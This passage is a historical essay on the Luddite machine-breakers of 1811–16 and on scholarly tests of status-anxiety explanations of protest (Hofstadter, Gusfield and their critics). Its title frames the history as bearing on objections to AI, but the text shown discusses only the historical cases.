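# What the history of resistance to machinery shows about substantive and status-driven objections to AI

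## The Luddites, and what makes an objection substantive or status-driven

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machinery between 1811 and 1816 in the name of Ned Ludd, a leader who did not exist. Their name later became an insult for anyone who dislikes new technology, but people were already arguing about their reasons during the machine-breaking. In March 1812 someone in Manchester printed a handbill headed "Fellow Weavers!" and signed only "An Old Weaver", which is reprinted in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* The writer compared the machine-breakers to ferrymen who "had the impudence to make a riot" over a new bridge across the Thames, even though it had spared thousands of people a toll, a wait for the tide and sometimes a lamed horse.

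Those ferrymen may have been defending the social standing they lost to the bridge. They may also have been unable to feed their children. The two motives look much the same to an observer. Historians, sociologists and economists have all tried to tell them apart, with the Luddites as the main test case.

### Two kinds of objection

A substantive objection is based on a harm, to the objector or to others, that an outsider can check for. A status-driven objection comes from a threatened loss of rank, esteem or exclusivity, and it would persist if the stated harm disappeared. Either kind of objection can be right or wrong. A weaver who predicts that a loom will halve his pay has made a substantive objection even if his pay then rises, because an outsider can check what he earns. Someone who objects only to losing rank may still point to a real harm, by luck or because it makes a better argument.

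An objection to a machine can concern the objector's income, the objector's standing, or harm to somebody else. People often confuse the first two because both are self-interested. A livelihood grievance, meaning a complaint about lost work, wages or conditions, is still substantive. Lost wages are a harm, and a wage book can show them even to a listener who may want to discount the word of a self-interested witness. The Old Weaver more or less accepted this. He allowed that "here and there one man has less employment" because of machinery, but asked what right a few had to complain when everybody else gained, so he was disputing only how much the harm should count.

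Loss of social standing hurts too, and perhaps it should count as a harm like any other. It is treated separately here because people seldom state it. Scholars who explain a protest by status anxiety, meaning distress at a group's loss of that standing, see it as a hidden cause behind the protesters' stated complaints about prices or quality. If they are right, fixing the prices or quality will not end the protest.

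Suppose a harbour employs a pilot to steer ships past a sandbank, then puts up guiding lights so that captains can steer in themselves. The pilot objects. She will lose her fees and her seat at the captains' table, which she has had for twenty years because nobody else knew the channel. She also says that storms move the sandbank but not the lights, so eventually a ship will run aground.

If the harbour guarantees the pilot's fees for life and she drops her objection, she was probably worried about income, though the shifting sandbank is still a danger whatever her motive. If she still objects, she may be concerned about the sailors' safety or about her own status. To tell which, the harbour can also survey the channel after every storm and move the lights to match. If she objects even then, she is most likely concerned about her status.

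Nobody gave the Luddites the pilot's two guarantees, so any answer about them has to come from indirect evidence. One useful kind is a comparison group of people with the same social position who did not protest. Without one, it is hard to say that the position caused the protest. The Luddites' stated complaints can't replace this evidence, because they mix substantive objections with status-driven ones. The historian Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, lists both threatened employment and demeaned skilled trades among the reasons why people attacked machines. In December 1811 a local newspaper, the *Nottingham Review*, explained that men were breaking frames because the goods made on them were "of little worth, are deceptive to the eye, are disreputable to the trade", and would therefore end in the trade's ruin (quoted in Randall 2006, *'Engines of Mischief'*). That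 explanation combines concerns about cheated buyers, the trade's good name and its survival.

### The trades and their machines

In the East Midlands the protesters were framework knitters, who made stockings on a machine. William Lee, probably a Nottinghamshire clergyman, is usually credited with inventing this stocking frame in 1589. It imitated the movements of hand-knitting, and according to Nottinghamshire HER's *Inventions from Nottingham*, Elizabeth I refused him a patent because she feared for the hand-knitters. By 1811 the frame was more than two centuries old, and the framework knitters depended on it for their living. Merchants called hosiers put work out to them in the villages around Nottingham and Leicester. Randall notes that few knitters owned their frames and that most owed a weekly rent, even when they had produced nothing.

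The wide frame held more needles in a row and produced a broad, flat piece of fabric. A worker then cut the shape of a stocking from the piece and sewed it up, whereas the older method knitted the stocking to shape. These "cut-ups" took less time and skill, and Knitting Together's *Luddite frame breaking* explains that hosiers paid less for them accordingly. Knitting Together dates the wide frame to 1776, and Randall says that knitters had long used such frames for pantaloons and other goods without dispute. The quarrel began when hosiers used them to make stockings. The wide frame still needed a knitter, but more people could do the work. Women and apprentices could work it with little training. So could "colts", the trade's word for workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required, as Binfield (2004), in *Writings of the Luddites*, explains. A demand to keep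 such people out of the work would be an exclusionary remedy, one that protects the objectors at the expense of other workers.

The Yorkshire croppers faced a worse threat. Randall thinks the shearing frame would have destroyed their trade entirely. Croppers finished woollen cloth, which comes off the loom with a rough surface. According to My Learning's *A Cropping Table*, the finisher raised the fibres, or nap, with a tool set with teasels (prickly seed heads), then drew a weighted blade across to shave the surface smooth. Binfield puts the weight of a cropper's shears at forty or fifty pounds. The gig mill raised the nap by machine, and the law had prohibited it since the reign of Edward VI in the sixteenth century. The shearing frame mechanised the cutting, so a much less experienced worker could finish a piece, although Binfield adds that the results were not as good as hand-cropped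 cloth. In 1809 Parliament repealed the old regulations on the woollen trade, and more owners around Huddersfield then began to install shearing frames.

In Lancashire and neighbouring Cheshire, the machine at issue was the power loom, which wove cloth by steam. Edmund Cartwright had built one around 1787 without commercial success. By 1811 improved versions could weave coarse calico, a plain cotton cloth, at a profit, and larger manufacturers were setting up factories full of them. Cotton weavers, who worked hand looms at home, had the most to lose. Binfield has found documents indicating that Luddites around Manchester also acted to defend the spinning trade.

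### The slump of 1811–12

All this happened during an economic crisis. Britain was at war with Napoleon, and from 1807 government decrees called the Orders in Council blockaded the European ports under French control. The United States responded in 1809 by closing its ports to British ships, and the Lancashire cotton and Yorkshire wool industries lost their large American markets. Randall reports that in April 1812 a meeting of Yorkshire merchants and manufacturers heard that more than £1,000,000 worth of cloth was lying unsold in warehouses. Hosiery had also gone out of fashion.

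Food prices rose at the same time because the harvests of 1810 and 1811 were poor. History Home gives the price of wheat in 1812 as 126s. 6d. a quarter, nearly twice what it cost three years later. Robert Baker, a magistrate writing from Nottingham in February 1812, described how the slump contributed to the dispute over pay. In many places a fifth of the frame workers had been out of work before the trouble started. Some hosiers, "not perhaps of the first reputation", offered them particular kinds of work at reduced rates, and hosiers who still paid the full rate were then undersold in London.

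Earl Fitzwilliam, the Crown's representative in the West Riding of Yorkshire, thought the disorder there was "the offspring of distress and want of employment" (quoted by The Victorian Web). Places without new machines were also in distress, and so were places outside Britain. Econlib's *The Continental System*, an economic history of Napoleon's blockade, records the same crisis in France, Amsterdam and the German trading ports. This makes it hard to check what the Luddites said. A knitter's pay might have fallen in 1811 because of the wide frame, the loss of American customers, or both, and he could not necessarily tell which. Binfield says that machines were not the major threat to these workers, only the most accessible target.

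### Outbreak and suppression

The trouble started early in 1811 at Arnold, a village near Nottingham, where knitters broke into workshops and took the jack-wires out of frames that were making cut-ups. This stopped the frames without ruining them. On 11 March, after a demonstration in Nottingham, a crowd went back to Arnold and smashed between fifty and sixty-three frames, by varying counts. The hosiers recommended a return to the old prices. The arrangement held through the summer but collapsed in the autumn, and in November the attacks resumed, with letters signed by Ned Ludd. The name came from a joke within the trade about an apprentice who was told to "square his needles" (adjust his frame) and supposedly flattened them with a hammer.

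At Bulwell on 10 November, gunfire killed one of the attackers, but the others got into the hosier's house and broke his wide frames. They left the ordinary ones intact. Selective targeting means attacking some machines, owners or uses and leaving others alone, and it matters a good deal to later arguments about motive. Knitting Together estimates that Luddites smashed about a thousand stocking frames over the whole period to 1817.

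Machine-breaking spread to Yorkshire in February 1812. Armed groups with blackened faces went round the small finishing shops near Huddersfield, and within about six weeks most of the shearing frames outside the big mills were broken or dismantled. The big mills were harder to attack. In April William Cartwright and a party of soldiers beat off a large assault on his mill at Rawfolds and fatally wounded two of the attackers. Later that month a group of Luddites shot dead another mill owner, William Horsfall, on his way home from market.

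In Lancashire and Cheshire the attacks overlapped with food riots and radical politics, and the crowds were far bigger. About 3,000 people destroyed looms at Stockport in mid-April. The defenders of a weaving factory at Middleton killed five people. On 24 April rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 steam looms.

By then the government had sent troops, usually put at 12,000. Randall's figures add up to slightly more, with 7,000 around Manchester, 4,000 in the Midlands and nearly 2,000 in Yorkshire, and he cites an estimate of perhaps 35,000 including local militia. Machine-breaking largely stopped in all three regions at the end of April 1812. There were later outbreaks, the last large one at Loughborough in June 1816, when sixteen men broke more than fifty lace frames at one firm. According to Navickas's *Loughborough Luddism and the Pentrich Rising*, the firm had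 just cut wages by a third.

Parliament had meanwhile increased the penalty for frame-breaking, which already carried up to fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony. The new Act, which Parliament's *The Frame Breaking Act* gives in full, became law on 20 March 1812. Breaking a stocking or lace frame became a capital crime, as did entering a building by force intending to break one. The Act also required anyone with a hired frame in the house to report its destruction to a magistrate within 48 hours of learning of it. It was due to expire in March 1814. It covered only the hosiery and lace trades, so it did not apply to the croppers' shearing frames or the weavers' power looms.

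Opponents of the bill complained that Parliament was legislating without knowing what had caused the riots. In the Commons debate of 17 February, recorded in Hansard's *Frame Work Bill*, one of them asked which member could say whether the cause was malice against masters for ill-treatment or a determination to destroy labour-saving machines. He wanted a committee to find out before Parliament legislated, but he did not get one.

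Ten days later, Lord Byron used his first speech in the Lords to oppose the bill. According to Hansard, he argued that one man on the new frames did the work of many while the rest were "left in consequence to starve", and that the product was inferior and known in the trade as "Spider work". He also said that larger machines might not have harmed the workers in a time of good trade, and he saw eighteen years of war as the deeper cause of their distress. The Lord Chancellor replied that the rioters were mistaken, since all these improvements "contributed to their advantage". The Earl of Lauderdale agreed with him on that point, saying that better machinery soon increased the demand for labour. Byron and these two disagreed about whether the harm existed and what had caused it.

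A special court at York held the trials in January 1813. The first case was a burglary, and three of the four accused were coal miners, as Luddite Bicentenary's *5th January 1813* (2013) records. On 8 January the authorities hanged George Mellor, William Thorpe and Thomas Smith for Horsfall's murder. The next day eight croppers went on trial for the attack on Rawfolds, and all pleaded not guilty, according to Luddite Bicentenary's *9th January 1813* (2013). The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* puts the total hanged at 17 men. It also includes an order of December 1811 that threatened death to anyone who informed on the frame-breakers.

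Because of the law and that threat, few Luddites had any reason to explain themselves. Mellor spent almost three months in prison and, according to Luddite Bicentenary's *8th January 1813* (2013), refused to say a word to the authorities. Historians studying the motives of men like him have had to rely largely on anonymous letters, petitions, and the pattern of what the crowds broke.

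## Status anxiety as an explanation of protest, and how scholars tested it

Unlike the Luddites, American reformers wrote at length about their reasons in speeches, magazines and memoirs. In the 1950s and 1960s, scholars studying these reformers made status anxiety a standard explanation of protest. They argued that well-off people who campaigned against monopolies, slavery or alcohol were reacting largely to their own loss of status. Other scholars then tested the argument against politicians' biographies and opinion surveys, and the evidence mostly didn't support it.

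These reformers were not objecting to machines, but the claim that a Yorkshire cropper was defending his rank is the same kind of argument as the one made about them, and it needs the same kind of evidence.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that status anxiety drives protest depends on a distinction the German sociologist Max Weber drew between class and status. Class depends on what goods or skills people can sell for an income, while status is the honour other people give them. Wendell and Tatalovich (2023), in *Status politics is the origin of morality policy*, credit Weber as the first scholar to argue that the two were fundamentally unlike. In one of his examples, an officer, a civil servant and a student have very different incomes but the same status, because they share an education and a way of life. A group could therefore lose status without losing income.

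The historian Richard Hofstadter used status anxiety to explain the rise of the Progressives, the American reformers who campaigned against big-business monopolies and corrupt city politics between about 1900 and 1914. Hardship could hardly be the reason, because most of the middle class had accepted conservative leaders during the crisis of the mid-1890s and turned to reform once prosperity returned. In *The Age of Reform* (1955), Hofstadter concluded that many of the leaders were Progressives "primarily because they were victims of an upheaval in status".

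Hofstadter argued that until about 1870, a lawyer, preacher or small manufacturer of moderate means could be one of the most important people in his town. Then the railways and big corporations produced far larger fortunes. The country had fewer than twenty millionaires in the 1840s, and by 1910 more than twenty probably sat in the Senate. Corporate agents and party bosses now overrode the old local families, even though these families were not getting poorer. "They were less important, and they knew it," Hofstadter wrote. He called them the Mugwump type, after the well-bred Republicans who deserted their party's presidential candidate in 1884.

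Hofstadter's evidence was mostly about who the reformers were. Alfred Chandler had looked up the careers of 260 leaders of the Progressive Party of 1912 and found 95 businessmen, 75 lawyers and 36 editors, but no farmers and only one trade union leader. George Mowry had done the same for 47 Californian Progressives, three-quarters of whom had been to college. Hofstadter also cited signs of wounded pride. Of 105 American patriotic societies founded between 1783 and 1900, many of them open only to people with the right ancestors, 71 dated from after 1870. He also quoted Walter Weyl, a writer of the period, who thought people hated the newly rich class "not for what it does but for what it is".

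Hofstadter also used status anxiety to explain why some Protestant clergy turned toward reform. During the labour unrest of the 1870s, some editors of Protestant papers wanted strikers mown down with Gatling guns if clubs failed to subdue them. By the 1890s a minority of ministers took a much milder view of strikes, and reforming ideas then spread through the main denominations. Hofstadter thought the country's problems were in many ways less acute after 1897 than before, so he looked for the cause in the ministers' own position: rich parishioners offended them, workers were leaving the churches, and their opinions counted for less each year. This is better evidence than a list of occupations because it compares the same profession at two dates. Still, ministers in 1897 had also seen twenty more years of industrial conflict, which could have changed their minds.

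In a 1956 essay, the historian David Donald explained the abolitionists, who campaigned against slavery, in much the same way, as members of a displaced elite. Other scholars applied this explanation to temperance, the campaign against alcohol. According to a reviewer in The New York Review of Books, Hofstadter thought Prohibition may have been a symbolic attack by rural, Protestant, old-stock Americans on an urban society they found threatening.

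The sociologist Joseph Gusfield wrote the fullest account of temperance in these terms, in his 1963 book *Symbolic Crusade*. He thought Hofstadter had conflated two kinds of politics. *Class Politics and Status Politics*, an extract from the book, separates politics that people use to vent a feeling from politics that they use to win respect. Hofstadter had written of people projecting their frustrations onto public issues, which Gusfield called expressive politics. A campaign of this kind need not relieve the frustration behind it. Gusfield's extreme example is the dancing mania that followed the Black Death, when people danced in the streets until they dropped.

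He reserved the term "status politics" for efforts to change how much respect a group receives, and these can succeed. If abstainers and drinkers disagree about how to live and the legislature sides with the abstainers, everybody can see whose way of life dominates, so the abstainers gain status even if people go on drinking.

### Four premises

Hofstadter, Donald and Gusfield differ about details, but an explanation of this kind depends on four claims:

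1. The group lost standing.
2. Its members felt the loss.
3. The loss moved them to act.
4. The cause they took up stood for that loss.

The first claim is the easiest to check. In *Richard Hofstadter's The Age of Reform*, a reassessment of the book after thirty years, Brinkley (1985) notes that critics denied that Hofstadter's displaced notables made up most of the Progressive movement, or the part that mattered most. They seldom denied that such people existed or that they were Progressives. Herbert Gutman and others found workers, immigrants and city machine politicians at the centre of some major reforms. Samuel Hays found upper-class business leaders in charge of several campaigns to reform city government. Robert Wiebe thought the core was a new middle class with close ties to the national economy. Most of these people had no long-standing local prominence to lose. Chandler's survey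 already contained a hint of the problem, since the southern businessmen in it belonged to a rising elite.

The notables may also have lost more than status. Brinkley points out that their wealth was shrinking fast relative to the new fortunes, and he thinks any sensible account of economic interests has to include that. If he is right, some of what Hofstadter called a status grievance was economic.

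It is much harder to establish whether the reformers felt a loss, because few people announce that they have joined a cause out of hurt pride. Robert Berkhofer, writing about Donald's abolitionists, seems to have wanted direct proof that they consciously saw their own standing as under threat, whether or not they were right. Clubb and Allen (1977), in *Collective Biography and the Progressive Movement*, reply that this puts an impossible burden of proof on the historian and doesn't fit what psychologists know. People develop ulcers and high blood pressure from stress they haven't noticed, and they keep attitudes long after forgetting the experiences that produced them. A man could become a reformer because his family had lost status, without realizing that this was the reason.

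Clubb and Allen are probably right about the psychology. But if a reformer's denial does not count against the explanation, some other evidence must be able to, or nobody could ever show the explanation to be false. This is why the dispute moved from what reformers wrote about themselves to how they compared with people who were not reformers.

### The missing comparison group

Mowry's finding that three-quarters of the California Progressives he studied were college graduates needs to be compared with the education of the state's conservative politicians. If three-quarters of them had also been to college, the figure would describe the kind of person who went into politics and could not explain why some became Progressives.

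As far as Clubb and Allen know, Robert Skotheim was the first to raise this issue, in a 1959 note on Donald's method. Skotheim discussed only the abolitionists, but Clubb and Allen think his comments applied equally to Chandler and Mowry. Richard Sherman pointed out that Chandler and Mowry had no control group in a 1963 article on Progressive leaders in Massachusetts. Hofstadter had partly recognized the problem himself. He admitted that nobody had yet studied reform leaders in both major parties, and he called the figures he had "suggestive".

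Clubb and Allen list five studies, including Sherman's, that the researchers or their readers took as explicit refutations of Hofstadter. David Thelen compared progressive and conservative Wisconsin legislators between 1897 and 1903 by occupation, education, birthplace, age and previous legislative experience, and found that none of these distinguished the average progressive from the average conservative. "No particular manner of man became a progressive," he wrote. Mowry came round to much the same view in 1972, although his own Californian figures had helped to start the argument.

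These comparisons showed that a reformer's motive can't be inferred from his background. They don't quite show that status played no part. A legislator's occupation and age are poor measures of how much status he had lost, since one fifty-year-old lawyer might have lost far more than another. The conservatives may also have been anxious about their status, and reacted by voting the other way.

That last possibility doesn't help Hofstadter much. By his own account, the Mugwumps of the 1870s and 1880s had roughly the same social grievance as the Progressives who succeeded them, but most of them were conservatives who distrusted universal suffrage and wanted little beyond honest government and lower tariffs. Their sons wanted popular government and were willing to regulate business. If losing rank can produce either kind of politics, something else has to explain which kind a person chose.

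Clubb and Allen also warn, in general terms, that two things can occur together because a third caused both. The growth of the corporations pushed old families aside and also helped corrupt legislatures. A man from an old family might have objected only to the corruption, and a historian would still find that displaced families produced reformers. The croppers are an even harder case, because the same shearing frame threatened both their rank and their wages.

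Scholars who explain protest by hardship need a comparison group too. Hofstadter thought that the Populists, a farmers' movement of the 1890s, were also partly reacting to a decline in rank. His critics answered that the farmers were in real economic trouble, but James Turner observed that nearly all farmers were in trouble and only some became Populists. Turner looked at where the movement was strong in Texas and suggested that isolation made the difference. Remote farmers faced extra costs and had less of the social life that might have reconciled them to the new economy. Low wages and expensive bread alone likewise don't explain why some people became Luddites, since many hungry people in 1812 broke no machines.

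### A test on survey data

Opinion surveys make the comparison easier because they include people on every side of a question. Wood and Hughes (1984), in *The Moral Basis of Moral Reform*, used the General Social Survey, which asks American adults about their lives and opinions. They measured support for the campaign against pornography from answers about pornography given between 1973 and 1980. Other sociologists had explained that campaign by status discontent.

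If that explanation is right, people whose social position tends to produce discontent should be more hostile to pornography than others. Wood and Hughes looked at several such groups, including people who had moved away from the countryside, where others may have shared and respected their way of life, and people who worked for themselves, as Hofstadter's notables had. They also looked at people whose status was "discrepant", meaning they ranked high on one measure, such as schooling, and low on another, such as income.

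A simple comparison between these people and everybody else could be misleading. Someone who has left a farming village may dislike pornography because of a religious upbringing, and would have disliked it just as much without moving. So Wood and Hughes controlled for religion, education, place of residence, age and sex, which they treated as signs of people's upbringing and surrounding culture. With these controls, the status variables had no effect. Wood and Hughes also reviewed historical evidence against status explanations of temperance and German Nazism, and concluded that they could explain moral reform without a special theory of status frustration.

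This result counts against the claim that a personal fall in rank sends people into moral campaigns. It is less damaging to Gusfield, because his competing groups were largely religious and cultural, such as Protestants and Catholics. A researcher who holds religion constant therefore removes part of the difference he thought mattered. Telling an interviewer that pornography is harmful is also different from campaigning against it. Status might matter more to the people who run a campaign than to those who merely agree with it, and opinion data can't settle that.

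### Whether the cause stood for the loss

Even if lost rank did move people to act, it would not explain why they chose one cause over another. Gusfield argued that the Progressives chose their reforms because these would "cut down to size" the corporate rich and the party bosses. Appointing civil servants on merit, breaking up trusts and enforcing anti-corruption laws would all humble the people who had overtaken the old families. But these measures would also have reduced corruption, so a voter who cared only about corruption would have supported them too. Thelen thought something like this happened in Wisconsin, where corporate misconduct and tax evasion affected almost everybody and so united people of different classes and ranks.

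Gusfield had the same difficulty with school desegregation, which was under way as he wrote. He called the struggle symbolic and said that better schooling for black children was "not the significant issue". It is hard to see how he could know this, since black parents could have wanted both equal respect and better schools.

Later sociologists focused less on the fear of losing rank. Wendell and Tatalovich distinguish three versions of the theory. Hofstadter thought people feared for their own prestige, and Gusfield thought they feared for the dominance of their culture. A third group, writing mostly in the late 1970s and the 1980s, thought people were trying to keep their way of life as society changed around them. For example, Moen found in a 1984 study that people supported school prayer because they were religious, and even more because they saw modern society as a threat to their values.

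Scholars classed this as status politics, but it is very different from a status-driven objection. A mother who wants her children to pray at school might want it just as much if nobody ranked one religion above another. She would lose the practice itself, and an outsider can check whether the school has dropped it.

Workers' rank and livelihood may be too closely linked to separate in this way. Brinkley cites the labour historian David Montgomery, who showed that workers fighting for control of the workplace wanted autonomy and prestige as well as the power to protect their earnings. A skilled trade that can decide who does the work and how fast gets both. Hofstadter mentioned workers and machines only in passing, when he wrote of musicians and building workers, "menaced by technological changes", who tried to set up "artificial safeguards for themselves". Their grievance was about livelihood,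 whether or not the safeguards were justified.

### The case for keeping the idea

Much of the hostility to status explanations comes from the suspicion that they are a polite way of calling people irrational. In *The Martin Duberman Reader*, the historian Martin Duberman objects to a stereotype of the abolitionists in which their campaign against slavery becomes "a mere disguise for personal anguish". Brinkley similarly criticizes Hofstadter for treating economic motives as rational and most others as a kind of delusion. Brinkley compares this with the Marxist idea of false consciousness, in which people fail to see their own real interests.

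The complaint largely doesn't apply to Gusfield's version. If respect is a real good and a law can confer it, then a group that campaigns for such a law is acting rationally. Its members may give misleading reasons for their campaign, but a company lobbying for a tariff may do the same.

Even Hofstadter's admirers don't always defend his claims about status anxiety. Robert Johnston praises him in a 2007 essay, also titled *The Age of Reform*, for noticing antisemitism and conspiracy theories among the Populists, and argues that he liked the Progressives more than his critics realised. But Johnston calls his insistence on status anxiety "methodologically flawed". He also repeats Peter Novick's awkward observation that, with minor exceptions, the scholars who criticised the Populists in the 1950s and 1960s were Jews from the Northeast, while those who defended them were gentiles from the South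 or Midwest. The historians' dispute could therefore itself be explained by their social backgrounds, which is the kind of explanation they were arguing about. Whether Populists printed antisemitic material still has to be checked in their newspapers, whatever the historians' backgrounds. Johnston goes through the evidence and finds that some did, and that most blamed bankers rather than Jews.

Ruonavaara (2021) tries more directly to rescue the theory in *Moral regulation as status politics*. The paper sets out what a person who joins a campaign would have to be like, and how status anxiety would lead them to join. This replaces a vague link between a declining group and a popular cause with steps that researchers can check. Ruonavaara also discusses two problems that older writers had mostly not addressed: the explanation comes from an outsider rather than the participants, and the outsider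 has to prove that the anxiety existed. With "due caution", Ruonavaara keeps status politics as one possible explanation of moral campaigns and of populism.

Wendell and Tatalovich say that sociologists have largely dropped the subject. Scholars of populism have taken it up again, and they tend to be more careful about rival causes. Gidron and Hall, in *The politics of social status*, treat status anxiety as the immediate cause of support for the populist right, and economic and cultural change as causes of that anxiety. On this view, a man who loses his job feels that he counts for less and so votes for the populist right. Evidence that he lost his job would then not count against status anxiety as an explanation, and evidence of his status anxiety would not count against job loss. *Status threat*, a study of reactionary movements in the United States, offers a status explanation while controlling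 for the psychological dispositions that other scholars had blamed. The theory in *Status, Symbols, and Politics* (2022) separates status from prejudice, identity, cultural difference and concrete threats to people's interests, as Hofstadter's critics would have liked him to do.

### The evidence a status explanation needs

To show that protesters acted out of status anxiety, a historian has to show that they lost rank before they protested, and has to distinguish that loss from a loss of income. Hofstadter's reformers were a good choice for separating the two because they were prosperous. For the croppers, it would help to find men who had moved to work that paid as well but carried less prestige, and to see whether they were still angry.

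Evidence that people felt a loss of status should come from a source other than their protest. Otherwise the argument is circular, because the protest is the only evidence of the anxiety that is supposed to explain it. Researchers could use private letters, or ask people in a survey where they stand in society before asking about the issue. Hofstadter's use of patriotic societies as evidence was reasonable, but he offered it only as a hint and did not check whether the societies' members were also the reformers.

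If status anxiety caused the protests, people who lost rank should have protested more often than similar people who kept it. Status anxiety also can't be the main explanation for the movement if many of the protesters never had any rank to lose, though it may still explain why some leaders protested.

It also matters whether the protesters' demands changed in response to facts about the harm. The demands of the abolitionists Duberman describes did. In the 1830s a number of them would have accepted a period of training before full freedom if the process began at once. By 1840 most had given this up, because even the most gradual plan had no wide support, the South would not give way, and they had seen how emancipation went in the British West Indies. Someone who cared mainly about his own lost position would have had less reason to change his demands for these reasons.

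The strongest evidence would come from removing the harm and seeing whether people still protested. Such cases are rare in history, but Nottingham in 1811 comes close, because frame-breaking subsided while the hosiers kept to the old prices. The lull suggests a dispute over pay more than one over rank, although good prices must have helped a knitter's standing too.

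## What the Luddites attacked, spared and asked for

For a long time historians thought the Luddites' motives hardly needed investigating. *The machine breakers* (Hobsbawm, 1952) quotes an otherwise excellent book from 1950 that called Luddism a "pointless, frenzied, industrial Jacquerie", a reference to the French peasant revolt. Another leading authority had attributed eighteenth-century rioting to high spirits. Hobsbawm thought such writers assumed that early workers reacted blindly to misery, as laboratory animals react to an electric current. On that assumption, the Luddites had no reasons for what they did, and there is no point in asking whether they were defending their wages or their rank.

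Hobsbawm studied which machines the crowds broke, which they left alone, and what they demanded in return for stopping. His 1952 essay began the revisionist history of the Luddites, which treats machine-breaking as purposeful bargaining or as a defence of custom.

### Bargaining by riot

Hobsbawm divided machine-breaking into two types. In one, which he called "collective bargaining by riot", workers had no quarrel with the machine but broke it because it belonged to an employer from whom they wanted something, usually better pay. At Melksham in 1738, for example, textile workers cut the warps in a Mr Coulthurst's looms because he had lowered the prices he paid for work. In 1802 the shearmen of Wiltshire, who finished cloth as the croppers did in Yorkshire, attacked mills but also burned clothiers' hayricks and kennels and cut down their trees, presumably because of who owned them.

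A strike would often have been harder to organise than frame-breaking. Framework knitters worked in small groups across many villages, had no strike fund, and could easily lose their work to a neighbour who carried on. Breaking the neighbour's frame prevented that. In 1814, when knitters were striking against the firm of J. and George Ray, Nottingham's town clerk explained that most of the Rays' workers owned their frames, so they only had to stop work. Most other hosiers controlled their workers by renting them frames, and the clerk thought that breaking those frames was perhaps the best way to coerce the hosiers.

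In the first Luddite action, at Arnold early in 1811, knitters took jack-wires from the frames to bargain with the hosiers. According to Griffin, they put the wires in local churches as "hostages" and would return them if the hosiers paid fair prices in cash, employed apprenticed men and stopped making cut-ups.

Hobsbawm's other type was hostility to new machines, especially those that saved labour. He accepted that many workers felt this hostility, but argued that they judged a machine by its effect on their employment and their customary standard of living, which he took to include freedom and dignity as well as money.

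As evidence for this, he noted that workers fought other threats as hard as they fought machines, and that they left some machines alone. Silk weavers in Spitalfields, London, rioted against a labour-saving loom in 1675, against people who wore printed calico in 1719, and against immigrants who worked for less than the usual rate in 1736. In Lancashire between 1778 and 1780, crowds spared spinning jennies, which spun many threads at once, if they had 24 spindles or fewer, but destroyed the larger ones, which suited only factories. Printers put up little resistance to power presses after 1815 but later fought typesetting machines, which threatened them with "wholesale downgrading".

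The jennies are good evidence that the crowds could discriminate between machines, though they had not always done so. Griffin records that when the first jennies appeared around Blackburn and Bolton in 1768 and 1769, people burned them and demolished weavers' houses that contained them. People grudgingly accepted the machine once the growing cotton industry had found work for those the jenny had displaced. Hobsbawm warned against reading too much into the episode. The printers are a weaker example because setting type and working a press were different jobs, so a typesetter had little reason to fight a new press. "Downgrading" could also mean a loss of pay, rank or both.

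Griffin describes a better comparison, involving the scribbling engine, which separated wool into long fibres ready for spinning. Northern workers broadly accepted it after some early opposition, because scribbling was only one of several jobs that a journeyman did in a clothier's workshop. In Wiltshire and Somerset, scribbling was a specialist's whole job, and resistance lasted longer there. The machine was the same, so the difference probably came from how much each group stood to lose. Hofstadter had no such comparison group for his reformers. The comparison still doesn't separate the loss of wages from the loss of rank, because a specialist scribbler could lose both.

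### Thompson, Randall and custom

*The Making of the English Working Class*, by the historian E. P. Thompson (1963), did more than any other book to change the Luddites' reputation. In the preface, Thompson set out to rescue "the Luddite cropper" and others like him from "the enormous condescension of posterity". He conceded that their hostility to industrialism may have been backward-looking. But he thought their aspirations were valid in terms of their own experience, and that historians should not judge people only by whether later events proved them right.

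In a chapter that Randall quotes, Thompson wrote that Luddism came when the government was abandoning the old laws that protected workers and imposing a free market "against the will and conscience of" working people. If so, the Luddites were objecting partly to the loss of legal protection, a loss that anyone can check in the statute book.

Thompson was openly on the Luddites' side. Bourdeau (2006), in *Le passé d'une désillusion*, credits him with combining Marxist politics and rigorous scholarship, and finds later politically committed writers on the subject less convincing as historians. Thompson thought the movement was close to revolution. In a 1970 book, Malcolm Thomis, one of his main opponents, saw little sign of that, but he agreed that the Luddites acted on purpose, describing machine-breaking as "a deliberate, calculated policy".

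Randall puts more weight on custom. He argues that the Luddites were defending ways of working that gave them some security and independence, and that they believed the law protected these customs. In the eighteenth century, workers had often rioted over such matters to get magistrates and employers to enforce the rules, and the riots could end in a settlement. Randall calls this "dialogue through disorder", and the Nottinghamshire knitters still expected it to work in 1811.

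### Nottinghamshire: "full price full fashion"

The knitters' legal case rested on a charter that Charles II granted to the Company of Framework Knitters in 1663. The charter set up a system for inspecting work and prosecuting people who sold substandard goods (Binfield 2004, *Luddites and Luddism*). It still had some legal force in 1808, when the Company won a case in the court of King's Bench against William Payne, who had opened his own business without being a freeman of the trade. According to Randall, the knitters believed that the charter allowed only stockings knitted to shape, and it did provide for the destruction of frames making "spurious articles".

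A declaration dated 1 January 1812, from "Ned Lud's Office, Sherwood Forest", took this argument as far as it could go. The writer, whose text is in Marxists Internet Archive's *A Luddite Manifesto in Nottinghamshire, 1812*, announced that the charter was still in force and that Parliament's 1788 Act against frame-breaking was void, because its promoters had obtained it by fraud. He then listed the frames that the knitters would destroy. They included:

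- net and warp frames that made particular kinds of poor work, or whose owners did not pay the prices agreed in 1809 and 1810;
- plain silk frames whose work did not match the proper gauge;
- any frame at all whose worker did not receive his pay in coin.

He condemned these frames for the goods they made or the pay their workers received, not for being new designs. He also said that fraudulent goods led to the "discredit and utter ruin of our trade", so he was worried about both its reputation and its survival.

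The song "General Ludd's Triumph", from about the same time, is simpler. In it, Ludd's anger is "entirely confined to wide frames / And to those that old prices abate", and he will stop when custom and law have established "full fashioned work at the old fashion'd price". A letter of March 1812 to the hosier George Rowbottom made the same two demands, warning that nobody in four named places would take out work unless it was "full price full fashion". The writer added a drawing of a gallows.

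Documents like these show what the writers wanted people to believe, and some writers had little to do with the movement. A Gloucestershire clothier received a letter from "E. LUD" demanding higher wages and cheaper grain, and the author turned out to be a fifteen-year-old employee. A song that praises Ludd for his restraint is also poor evidence of actual restraint. A better test is whether the attacks stopped when the hosiers gave way.

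After the hosiers recommended the old prices in March 1811, attacks became rare until the autumn. The recommendation covered only stockings knitted to shape, and the hosiers did not promise to give up wide frames. If the knitters had cared only about keeping less skilled people off those frames, this offer should not have satisfied them.

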